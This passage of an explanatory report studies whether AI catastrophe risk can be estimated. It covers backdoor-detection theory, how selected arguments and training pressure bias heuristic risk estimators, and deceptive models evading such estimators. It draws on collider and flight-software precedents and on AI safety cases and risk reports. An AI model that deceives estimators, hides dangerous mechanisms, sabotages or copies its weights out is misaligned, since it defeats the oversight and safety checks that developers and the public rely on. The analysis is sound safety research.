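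A defender with limited time can do much less. If a fast algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, the same voting method gives a fast defender for that class. But Christiano and colleagues prove that for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are essentially as expressive as neural networks, no fast defender does noticeably better than chance. The proof assumes two standard cryptographic tools, one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Such obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. In the proof, the altered circuit differs from the original on only one of its $2^n$ inputs, and a fast defender given that input and the circuit's complete description can't reliably tell whether the circuit was altered.

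Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. Christiano and colleagues find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense, as most networks already are to people trying to reverse-engineer them.

The structure of some simple models does reveal a trigger. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which determines the answer. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the attacker can change the answer on at most one input in $10^{18}$. The trigger must then lead to a leaf at least 30 tests deep in either the original tree or the altered one, because two shallower leaves that both contain the trigger would share more inputs than the attacker can change. A random input gets that deep in the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one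 in a million. The defender only has to run the tree once and count the tests.

This is the kind of defence the Center hopes for, because it examines how the output came about and needs no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues say they have no other examples. They also describe an obstacle, a pair of logical formulas that differ on a single input even though every gate in the altered formula receives only common combinations of values. A defender who checked for rare events one gate at a time would find nothing unusual.

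The theorem about circuits also suggests a way around obfuscation. The attacker in the proof uses a secret key to build the circuits, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. Developers who train their own model have similar inside information, because they can record the data, the random choices and every intermediate version of the weights. This is the Center's reason for watching training instead of inspecting the finished model. As Winer describes it, whenever the model learned a fact, that fact would also enter the explanation. For instance, a model might learn that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. If it planned to exploit this, the estimate would reflect the danger even though no human knew the chemistry.

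No theorem yet shows that a training record is enough. Christiano and colleagues call for research on versions of the game in which the defender learns more about how the attacker built the function. A developer who starts from weights that another company trained may not have the training record.

### True facts, chosen to mislead

A search for explanations may succeed, but a person or system that benefits from a low estimate may choose which ones to use. This isn't a problem for a proof checker, because it rejects any invalid proof, whoever supplies it. A heuristic estimator also receives its arguments from outside, but even true arguments can make its estimate inaccurate.

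Christiano and colleagues illustrate heuristic estimation with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. With no further information, the expected value of each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. After proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

Somebody who wanted a low estimate could submit proofs only for the eleven digits below 4.5, which add up to 18. The estimator would still count 4.5 for each of the other nine, for a total of 58.5. Proofs for only those nine digits, which add up to 60, would give an estimate of 109.5. Every proof is correct in both cases. From the eleven proofs of small digits, a proof checker could certify only the much vaguer but true claim that the sum lies between 18 and 99, since each remaining digit can be anything from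 0 to 9.

The same bias can arise without bad intentions. The Alignment Research Center expects explaining everything a model does to be too hard, and suggests concentrating on behaviour that could be catastrophic. Suppose researchers examine every suspicious mechanism until they find a reason to think it harmless, but spend little time on how harmless-looking mechanisms might combine. Their estimate of the risk would be too low even if all their findings were correct.

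Christiano and colleagues look for a general rule that a good estimator should satisfy, and propose that it shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. One version of the rule is

$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

The current estimate should be the best guess of what the estimate will be after further arguments. Similarly, a forecaster who expects to raise a forecast tomorrow should raise it today.

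The rule doesn't protect against selected arguments, because it only covers further arguments that are fixed in advance. The estimator in the square-root example obeys the rule, but somebody who looks at all twenty digits before choosing which proofs to submit can still mislead the estimator.

The rule is also hard to apply, since an estimator could satisfy it by treating questions about its own output as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried the more concrete requirement that errors average out over a stated family of problems. Even simple cases caused difficulties. In one, combining two sensible estimates by linear regression was computationally intractable. In another, regression sometimes gave a negative estimate for a quantity that can't be negative. They rejected the requirement and have no replacement they find satisfactory.

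One proposed remedy for selected arguments is surprise accounting, which would count each calculation in an explanation against it. A search would then favour short explanations over long lists of convenient facts. But proponents of surprise accounting concede that it wouldn't stop a selected argument from misleading an estimator that received it.

Checking that its explanations are true would multiply the time the estimator needs by the number of weights, according to the Alignment Research Center, which doesn't expect that to be practical. With a billion weights, an estimate that now took one second would take about 32 years. Checking for truth wouldn't be sufficient anyway, since all the proofs about square roots were true. Whoever chooses the explanations must also have no stake in a low estimate.

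### The lowest of a thousand estimates

An unbiased estimator can still badly understate risk when developers act on its lowest estimates. Suppose 1,000 models each have a true risk of $10^{-6}$, and the estimator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. About two-thirds of the estimates will then fall between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$.

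The lowest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations below the average. If the developers choose the model with the lowest estimate, that estimate will therefore be near $10^{-9.2}$, or 6 in 10 billion. The chosen model is no safer than the other 999, and its estimate is more than 1,500 times too low.

Selection reduces the true risk if the models differ in how safe they are. If the true risks also vary by one order of magnitude around $10^{-6}$, the lowest estimate will be around 3 × $10^{-11}$, while the true risk of that model will typically be around 5 × $10^{-9}$. The developers have found a model about 200 times safer than a typical one, but its estimated risk is still too low by a factor of about 200.

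Training can put much more pressure on the estimate than choosing among finished models, because each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the estimate fastest. Suppose one kind of change to the weights lowers the true risk, and another lowers only the estimate. If both kinds lower the estimate equally fast, half of its fall, counted in orders of magnitude, will reflect a fall in the true risk. If the second kind lowers the estimate three times as fast, gradient descent also moves three times as far in that direction, so the second kind accounts for nine-tenths of the fall. If the estimate was accurate at $10^{-6}$ and training lowered it to $10^{-16}$, the true risk would then be $10^{-7}$.

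All of this requires only that some of the estimator's errors depend on the model's weights, which is true of every imperfect estimator. The model does not have to be deceptive or have any information that an estimator exists.

The Center's "train and explain" conjecture doesn't rule the problem out. Under the conjecture, each kind of network has an estimator that works for every training algorithm, including one that trains on the estimate. But the explaining algorithm may depend on the training algorithm. Here, the training algorithm would also have to run the explaining algorithm to get its estimates, so each would depend on the other, and the conjecture doesn't imply that a matching pair exists.

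### Alarm and reassurance

An estimate that a model or its training can push down may still be useful, depending on whether it is high or low. Suppose, as an invented but plausible example, that 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive and the other 900 are benign. The estimator gives a low estimate for 99% of the benign models and 40% of the deceptive ones.

Deceptive models will produce 40 of the 931 low readings, so a low reading cuts the probability of deception from 10% to 4.3%. They will produce 60 of the 69 high readings, so a high reading raises the probability to 87%.

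Now suppose that manipulation lets 95% of the deceptive models get a low reading.

| Deceptive models with a low reading | Chance of deception before the reading | After a low reading | After a high reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 4.3% | 87% |
| 95% | 10% | 9.6% | 36% |

A low reading now gives almost no reassurance, since it lowers the probability of deception only from 10% to 9.6%. But a high reading still more than triples that probability. Manipulation makes deceptive models look benign without making benign models look deceptive, so a high reading remains five times as common among deceptive models as among benign ones.

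The alarm now goes off much less often, exposing only 5 of the 100 deceptive models, down from 60. Developers who never see a high reading might have safe models or a manipulated estimator, and they can't tell which from the readings alone.

A high risk estimate also gives the developers something to investigate. The explanation behind it may identify a mechanism, and they can look for inputs that activate it or examine how it arose in training. After a low estimate, they would have to look for a mechanism that the explanation left out.

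Developers need to know how often deceptive models get low readings before they can say how much reassurance a low reading gives. They could measure this by deliberately training some models to be deceptive, but models that become deceptive in ordinary training might evade the estimator more often. The measurement would also have to account for the effect of training on the estimate, since the change from 40% to 95% removes the reassurance.

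### Keeping an estimator out of training

If developers train every model until its estimated risk is low, a low final estimate doesn't indicate which models are safe. Their safety depends on whether the training removed deception or only hid it from the estimator.

In the case without manipulation, 69 of the 1,000 models had high readings, and 60 of those 69 were deceptive. The developers could discard the 69, which would leave 931 models, 4.3% of them deceptive. Or they could train the 69 until their readings were low and keep all 1,000. If this training removed the deception from half of the 60 and only hid it in the rest, 7% of the 1,000 would be deceptive. Training would have to remove the deception from at least 58 of the 60 to leave a smaller share of deceptive models than discarding would.

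This favours using the estimator only as a test, but training against it can work better if deception is common. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 models are deceptive. Discarding the models with high readings then leaves 459, of which 360, or 78%, are deceptive. Training that cured only half of the 540 deceptive models with high readings would leave 630 deceptive models out of 1,000, or 63%. A developer who can afford to train only one large model also can't discard it and choose another.

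Another argument for training on the estimate is that a poor estimate of probability can still be a good guide to improvement. In the example where only a tenth of the improvement was real, the true risk fell from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$. Ordinary adversarial training might not have reduced the risk at all if the failure was too rare for any red team to find. The developers would be making a mistake only if they reported the estimated $10^{-16}$ as the actual risk.

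They could get some of both benefits by training on one estimator and keeping another for the final test. In the example of 1,000 equally risky models, a second estimator with independent errors would typically give an estimate near the chosen model's true risk of $10^{-6}$, which would expose the mistake. But two estimators built on the same theory are likely to miss the same structure. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the second estimate would typically be about $10^{-9}$ and would appear to confirm the first.

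The second estimator also becomes less reliable if developers respond to each high reading by changing the training and trying again, because this selects for models whose risk it underestimates. If ten attempts all left the true risk unchanged, the lowest of ten independent readings would typically be about 35 times too low. The test is most useful if developers use it rarely and decide beforehand how they will respond to a high reading.

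Holding an estimator back from training is a particular problem for the Center's procedure, which is meant to put everything the model learns into the explanation so that training has as few errors as possible to exploit. If the second estimator relies on structure that the first one lacks, the developers have trained on a weaker estimator than they could have had. A second estimator that relies on the same structure will tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

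## The Large Hadron Collider and flight software: earlier claims of tiny probabilities

An estimate can be badly wrong even when nobody has trained a model against it, because the reasoning behind it may be mistaken. Physicists faced this problem when they had to show that a particle collider wouldn't destroy the Earth, as did aviation engineers when safety targets for airliners called for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

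### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, it really gives the chance of disaster *if its argument is sound*. Let q be that figure, f the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and r the risk of disaster if it does. The chance of disaster, all told, is

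$$q\,(1-f) + r f.$$

The report supplies only q, so its readers have to judge f and r for themselves.

Take the detector that reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, for which the estimate was $10^{-18}$. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument for this figure has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then

$$10^{-18} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6},$$

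which is a trillion times the estimate. Ord and colleagues start from an estimate of $10^{-9}$, use the same figures for the flaw, and also get about one in a million. Making the estimate a billion times smaller therefore lowers the overall risk by only 0.1%.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Journals don't retract every flawed paper, so the share with flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on calculating them correctly.

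An estimate can also be wrong because the model leaves something out or the background theory is inadequate, and rechecking the arithmetic would catch neither mistake. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of the first. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is an example of the second. He calculated that it was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within.

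A flaw in an ordinary estimate could mean that the true risk is higher or lower, but there is almost no room below $10^{-18}$, so practically any correction raises the number. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that where no mechanism for harm is plausible, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that people should take an estimate of $10^{-9}$ at face value, the remaining 10% chance that they were right would raise it to about $10^{-7}$.

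### The collider's safety arguments

The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides protons at very high energies. Before it started up, some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets. CERN asked five physicists to examine these fears, and they published their findings in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008).

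Their most general argument is based on cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the atmosphere. More than 3 × $10^{22}$ cosmic rays with at least the collider's energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The collider was expected to produce about $10^{17}$ collisions in each of its two main detectors. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of the whole experiment about 100,000 times on the Earth and a billion times on the Sun, and both still exist.

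The cosmic-ray argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything new it creates keeps moving at high speed and might pass straight through the Earth. The collider's beams meet head-on, so their products can be slow enough to remain inside the Earth.

Ellis and colleagues close the gap for black holes with further arguments. Physicists expect such small black holes to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, though no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect this radiation directly. If black holes don't evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, because the process that would neutralize them depends on physics very similar to that of evaporation. The Earth and the Sun would then have stopped billions of charged black holes made by cosmic rays, with no visible effect. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even stable,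 neutral black holes, and any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed these stars long ago.

Ord and colleagues praise this kind of structure because each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, all three would fail with probability $10^{-9}$. The black-hole arguments may be better than independent ones in one respect, because if the first fails, the second is more likely to hold. But a mistake that affected all three would remove most of the benefit. Even if such a mistake had a probability of only 1 in 100,000, it would be 10,000 times as likely as three separate failures.

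The CERN report gives no probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have never published one for disaster caused by black holes, but Michelangelo Mangano, one of the report's five authors, spoke at a conference of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Such a figure gives almost no more assurance than a claim of $10^{-18}$, because the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than either.

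Real safety arguments do have flaws, as did the one for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an earlier machine in the United States. One influential analysis put the risk of producing a dangerous strangelet at less than 2 × $10^{-9}$ per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they still found the risk to be tiny, below $10^{-12}$ per year.

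Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk from the Large Hadron Collider would have to be to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument times the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 1.5 × $10^{-7}$. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure, and that the safety report shouldn't settle the question. The collider has since run for years without harm, but it would very probably have done so even if the risk had been one in a million.

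### A billion hours without a failure

The collider's critics were worried about a single experiment, but airliners fly every day, so engineers state their safety targets as rates. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) quote a target of less than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft. This target isn't excessive, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met it would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many such systems. The official target excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify the other risks.

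Testing can't show that software meets such a target. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average it would run for $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. If the program reads its inputs ten times a second, it can fail on no more than about 3 inputs in $10^{15}$ to meet the target.

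Even if engineers extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed, reaching the target could require an impractical amount of testing. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was removed and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

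Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit from Bayesian statistics. For someone who starts with no opinion about a program, a period without failures gives only an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. A thousand hours of perfect operation therefore supports a median time to failure of another thousand hours, and a median of a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing. A strong prior belief could make up for missing test hours, but it would need justification. Even if a company's development method had succeeded on all of its previous 20 projects, the same sort of calculation would give a 1 in 22 chance of failure on the next.

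Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. This multiplies probabilities as the three-condition detector does, and Butler and Finelli show that testing can't justify doing so at these levels. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be around $10^{-10}$ per hour, but the true rate might be $10^{-7}$. At either rate, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure.

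John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether 27 versions of one program failed independently. Over a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicts. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. The experiment could detect the excess only because the programs failed fairly often. As Butler and Finelli note, such experiments can disprove a model of joint failures but can never confirm it for extremely reliable software.

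Software this reliable may well exist, but it is difficult to know that before it has flown for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini report that the certification guidelines for airliners therefore set no numerical requirement for software errors and asked for good engineering practice instead. British nuclear guidelines, by contrast, forbade anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

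### The probability that a component is perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply small probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it has no design fault that would ever cause a critical failure.

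Let $p_A$ be the probability that the primary system fails on a given demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the secondary system is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect secondary system fails whenever the primary one does, so both fail with probability at most $p_A \times p_B$. The probabilities can be multiplied because whether the secondary system is perfect doesn't vary between demands. A hard demand may make both systems more likely to fail, but it can't make a perfect system imperfect.

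Estimating the probability that a component is perfect also helps bound the risk over long periods of use. The chance of failure implied by a failure rate grows with every hour of operation, but a component with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever failing through a design fault.

But people assessing the two systems may have doubts that apply to both. For instance, both teams may have misunderstood what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term $C$ for common causes, which gives a bound of about $C + p_A p_B$. With $C = 10^{-5}$, $p_A = 10^{-3}$ and $p_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound is $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Improving both systems to $10^{-4}$ would cut $p_A p_B$ to $10^{-8}$, but the bound would still be about $10^{-5}$ because of $C$. This treatment may still be too simple, because an assessor's beliefs about $p_A$ and $p_B$ will not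 be independent, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) stress in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

A proof of correctness is evidence that software is perfect, but not a guarantee, because the specification may be wrong. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel although its other tanks held plenty. Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to flawed requirements, under which a computer that couldn't send its commands to the fuel pumps counted as the healthier of two. Proving that the software met those requirements would not have helped.

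### Proofs, regret bounds and estimates under the same test

The chance of a flaw applies to every kind of assurance, though the likely flaws differ.

| Possible flaw | Computer-checked proof | Regret bound | Heuristic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in the derivation | Very unlikely | Possible, unless a computer checks the proof | Possible |
| Wrong definition of harm | In the specification | In the reward | In the catastrophe detector |
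| Wrong description of the world | In the permitted inputs or the hardware model | In the hypotheses or the assumption of no traps | In the input distribution or the limit K |
| Structure that nobody noticed | Cannot make the proof invalid | Cannot make the theorem invalid | Can make the number far too low |

All three can fail through a wrong definition of harm or a wrong description of the world. An estimate can also fail through missed structure, and how much this matters depends on how likely it is compared with the shared flaws. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the definition or description is seriously wrong. If missed structure adds 0.1%, an estimate has a 1.1% chance of a serious flaw, and a proof would hardly improve on it. If missed structure adds 10%, the total is about 11%, and a proof would remove most of that risk.

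Nobody has measured this chance for large trained networks. In the small cases where people could check them, estimates ranged from almost exact, for the network that picks the largest of ten numbers, to more than $10^{17}$ times too low, for the first Sudoku count. The theorem about random networks limits only the average error. This evidence gives little support for a figure as low as 0.1%, and even less if developers have trained the model to lower its estimate. So the added term probably matters for now. It could become negligible if mechanistic estimators built up a good record on trained networks while catastrophe detectors remained crude.

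The risk given a flaw may also be much higher for an AI model than for a collider. An error in a physics paper doesn't make black holes more dangerous, but the structure that an estimator misses may be the mechanism by which a deceptively aligned model would cause a catastrophe. If the risk given a flaw were close to 1 instead of 1 in 1,000, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would make the overall risk about 1 in 1,000, however low the estimate.

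A flawed proof can leave people just as ignorant of the true failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini observed that if a proof is wrong, the rate could be anything from very low to very high. They also thought it would be quite difficult to say how likely a proof is to be wrong. Computer checking has since made mistakes in the derivation much less of a worry, but it can't give a probability that the specification is right.

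### Doubts about numbers for doubt

Some safety engineers object to putting any number on the chance of a flaw. Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed the available methods in a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They found that the methods can give implausible results, and that proponents typically offered an example that worked instead of evidence that the method was reliable. They recommended further validation before anyone relies on these methods to decide whether a critical system is fit for use.

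Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, accept part of this criticism. They no longer recommend their earlier methods for general use. One of these methods adds up the doubts about each part of an argument. The total grows with the number of parts, so confidence in the conclusion always comes out very low. Their proposed replacement accounts for how the parts support one another, and they argue that it avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. They also use the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 to show how numbers can mislead. Engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

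The same accident can support the opposite conclusion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and argues that rough, contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the choices.

Adding up the doubts about each part of an AI safety argument sets a very demanding standard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of an argument that a model couldn't help with cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, and 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. By the same rule, reducing the doubt about the whole to one in a million would require no more than one in seven million for each part. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method can reach the confidence that catastrophic harms would require, though they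 note that several different arguments for the same claim might help.

Assessors can also avoid committing to a single number. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider a collection of possible prior beliefs about a program and calculate the worst prediction that any of them gives after testing. Somebody must decide which beliefs belong in the set, as with an infra-Bayesian hypothesis. If the set includes a prior that gives a hidden flaw a large enough probability, no feasible amount of testing will bring the worst prediction down to one in a billion.

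## A safety case that rests on an estimate

A developer who wanted to release an AI model because its estimated probability of causing a catastrophe was low would have to justify relying on that estimate. Engineers usually present this kind of justification in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Six industries in the UK use this method, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) adapts it to advanced AI.

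### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim, for example that a system has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe during a stated period of use. Developers use arguments to divide this claim into smaller ones, and divide those again, until each remaining claim is narrow enough to support with a test, an audit or a proof. They can draw the result as a tree to show reviewers which claims depend on which.

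In Clymer and colleagues' framework, the developers first describe everything they want to deploy, including the human staff and the monitoring software. They then replace "no catastrophe" with a list of specific outcomes, such as the model copying its own weights off the company's servers. Next they justify the claims that don't depend on the model's behaviour, such as the claim that thieves can't steal the weights. Finally they divide the system into small groups, such as one model and the program that watches it, and argue that these groups are unlikely to cause a listed outcome, either alone or together.

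The developers can also give each claim a probability and combine them, as engineers have done for some NASA spacecraft. If the case needs both A and B, the chance that both hold is P(A | B) × P(B). If either would be enough, the chance that at least one holds is

$$1 - [1 - P(A \mid \text{not } B)]\,[1 - P(B)].$$

Suppose A and B are two arguments for the same claim, each with a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if A fails in half the cases where B does, both fail 1 time in 200.

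In the framework, developers can make four kinds of argument: that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that their safeguards would stop it, that it wouldn't try, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe. A low estimated probability of catastrophe would mostly support the third, that the model wouldn't try. That argument has to deal with distribution shift and with "black swans", inputs too rare to turn up in testing. Clymer and colleagues doubted that anyone could rule out such inputs for every copy of a model, and suggested setting up systems so that a catastrophe would require several models to misbehave at once. This helps only if their failures are mostly independent, and models that were all pretending to be safe could fail together.

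They rated formal proof as strong evidence but hardly practical. They knew of no formal property whose proof would be enough to show that a model could be trusted.

### Risk reports in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Anthropic applied the idea to models it had already released. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that these models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's Sam Bowman, in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, called the report the first document from a leading AI company that could reasonably be described as a safety case for loss of control.

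Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rates three kinds of risk as very low, in some cases adding "but not negligible". It rates the fourth, help with novel chemical or biological weapons, as low with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

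All these ratings are in words, without probabilities. In the reports, Anthropic does give a number for the size of the threat, prioritizing sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by roughly half or more. But it gives no number for the chance that such sabotage happens.

The August report comes closest to a calculation. It divides misalignment into forms already known, unknown forms that would show up across many inputs, and unknown forms that appear only in particular contexts. For each of these it factors the risk as

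$$P(\text{it occurs}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid \text{it occurs}] \times \text{share of harm not prevented}.$$

The entries are again words such as "low" and "somewhat low", which nobody can multiply. If "low" could mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the product of two low entries could range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi went through the claims one at a time. The most important is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or act against the company without leaving signs. Anthropic concedes that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. To thezvi, the argument about misalignment that appears only in particular contexts seemed weak, amounting to little more than the company's past experience. A good internal estimate would help most here, because past experience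 contains few examples of rare contexts.

Anthropic also allowed for mistakes in its own reasoning. Its claims together implied a very low risk, but it rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain of those claims. Ord and colleagues make the same kind of adjustment numerically when they add the chance that an argument is flawed.

Outside reviewers have begun to look for such flaws. Clymer and colleagues had recommended that independent experts write a "risk case" against each system, so that regulators could put the system on trial. The nonprofit evaluator METR did something similar for the part of the February report that rates the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version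 in response. METR also ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic bases none of its ratings on a probability of catastrophe calculated from a model's internals, and nobody has an estimator that could calculate one for a model of this size. Interpretability plays a smaller role. In April, Anthropic took further reassurance from what it called a limited amount of investigation inside recent models.

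### A worked risk budget

Suppose that the estimator did exist. A company wants to let an AI agent take a billion actions over the next year, and its top claim is that the chance of a catastrophe in that year is below 1 in 1,000. The estimator gives a probability of $10^{-18}$ per action. The company assumes that this could be up to 100 times too low, and that no input is more than 1,000 times as likely in use as in the distribution it analysed. The risk for the year is then at most

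$$10^9 \times 10^{-18} \times 100 \times 1{,}000 = 10^{-4}.$$

The catastrophe detector catches only half of all catastrophes, so the company doubles its estimate to $2 \times 10^{-4}$. It adds another $10^{-4}$ for the chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe follows. The total is 3 in 10,000, which is within the limit.

| Part of the budget | Value | Evidence it would need | Evidence in 2026 |
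|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the year | $10^9$ | Usage records and an enforced cap | Available |
| Estimate per action | $10^{-18}$ | An estimator that works on large trained networks | None |
| Estimator error | At most 100 times | Checks against known answers on similar networks | None near $10^{-18}$ |
| Distribution shift | At most 1,000 times | Records of real inputs and control over new ones | Some for ordinary use, none for unforeseen signals |
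| Detector | Catches half | Trials on realistic catastrophes | Some, from tests of monitors |
| Flawed argument | $10^{-4}$ | A long record of similar arguments | None |

Today, a company could defend only the entry for the number of actions. The closest evidence on estimator error comes from the experiments on rare outputs, which checked estimates only down to about $10^{-9}$ and found large errors even there.

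Nobody can count events with a probability of $10^{-18}$, but testers could build networks whose probability of misbehaving they already know. For example, a network that misbehaves only when 60 random bits match a fixed pattern does so with probability $2^{-60}$, or about $10^{-18}$. Clymer and colleagues propose a similar "testbed", in which one model misbehaves on a narrow set of inputs and another doesn't, and the developers have to tell which is which without seeing either misbehave. They rate testbeds as practical but only moderately strong, because results on planted faults may not carry over to faults that arise in training. To show that the estimator is more than 100 times too low on fewer than 1 network in 10,000, testers would also have to try it on about 30,000 networks without seeing one such error.

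A company could compare its usage records with the inputs it analysed, which might justify allowing a factor of 1,000 for everyday distribution shift. But rewording a single request can change the estimated risk by far more than that, and no usable limit covers a signal like the prime factors of RSA-2048.

Trials can show how often a detector catches the catastrophes testers think of, but they reveal little about kinds of harm nobody has thought of. Current trials also don't cover whole systems. For example, when Anthropic tested how well its monitoring of Mythos Preview's training withstood deliberate attack, it tested only one key component.

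### How much the budget can absorb

The multiplied part of the budget could grow by a factor of 4.5 before the total reached 1 in 1,000. That would allow either an estimator error of 450 instead of 100 or a distribution shift of 4,500 instead of 1,000, but not both. The claim would fail if the detector caught 10% of catastrophes instead of half, because the total would then be 1.1 in 1,000.

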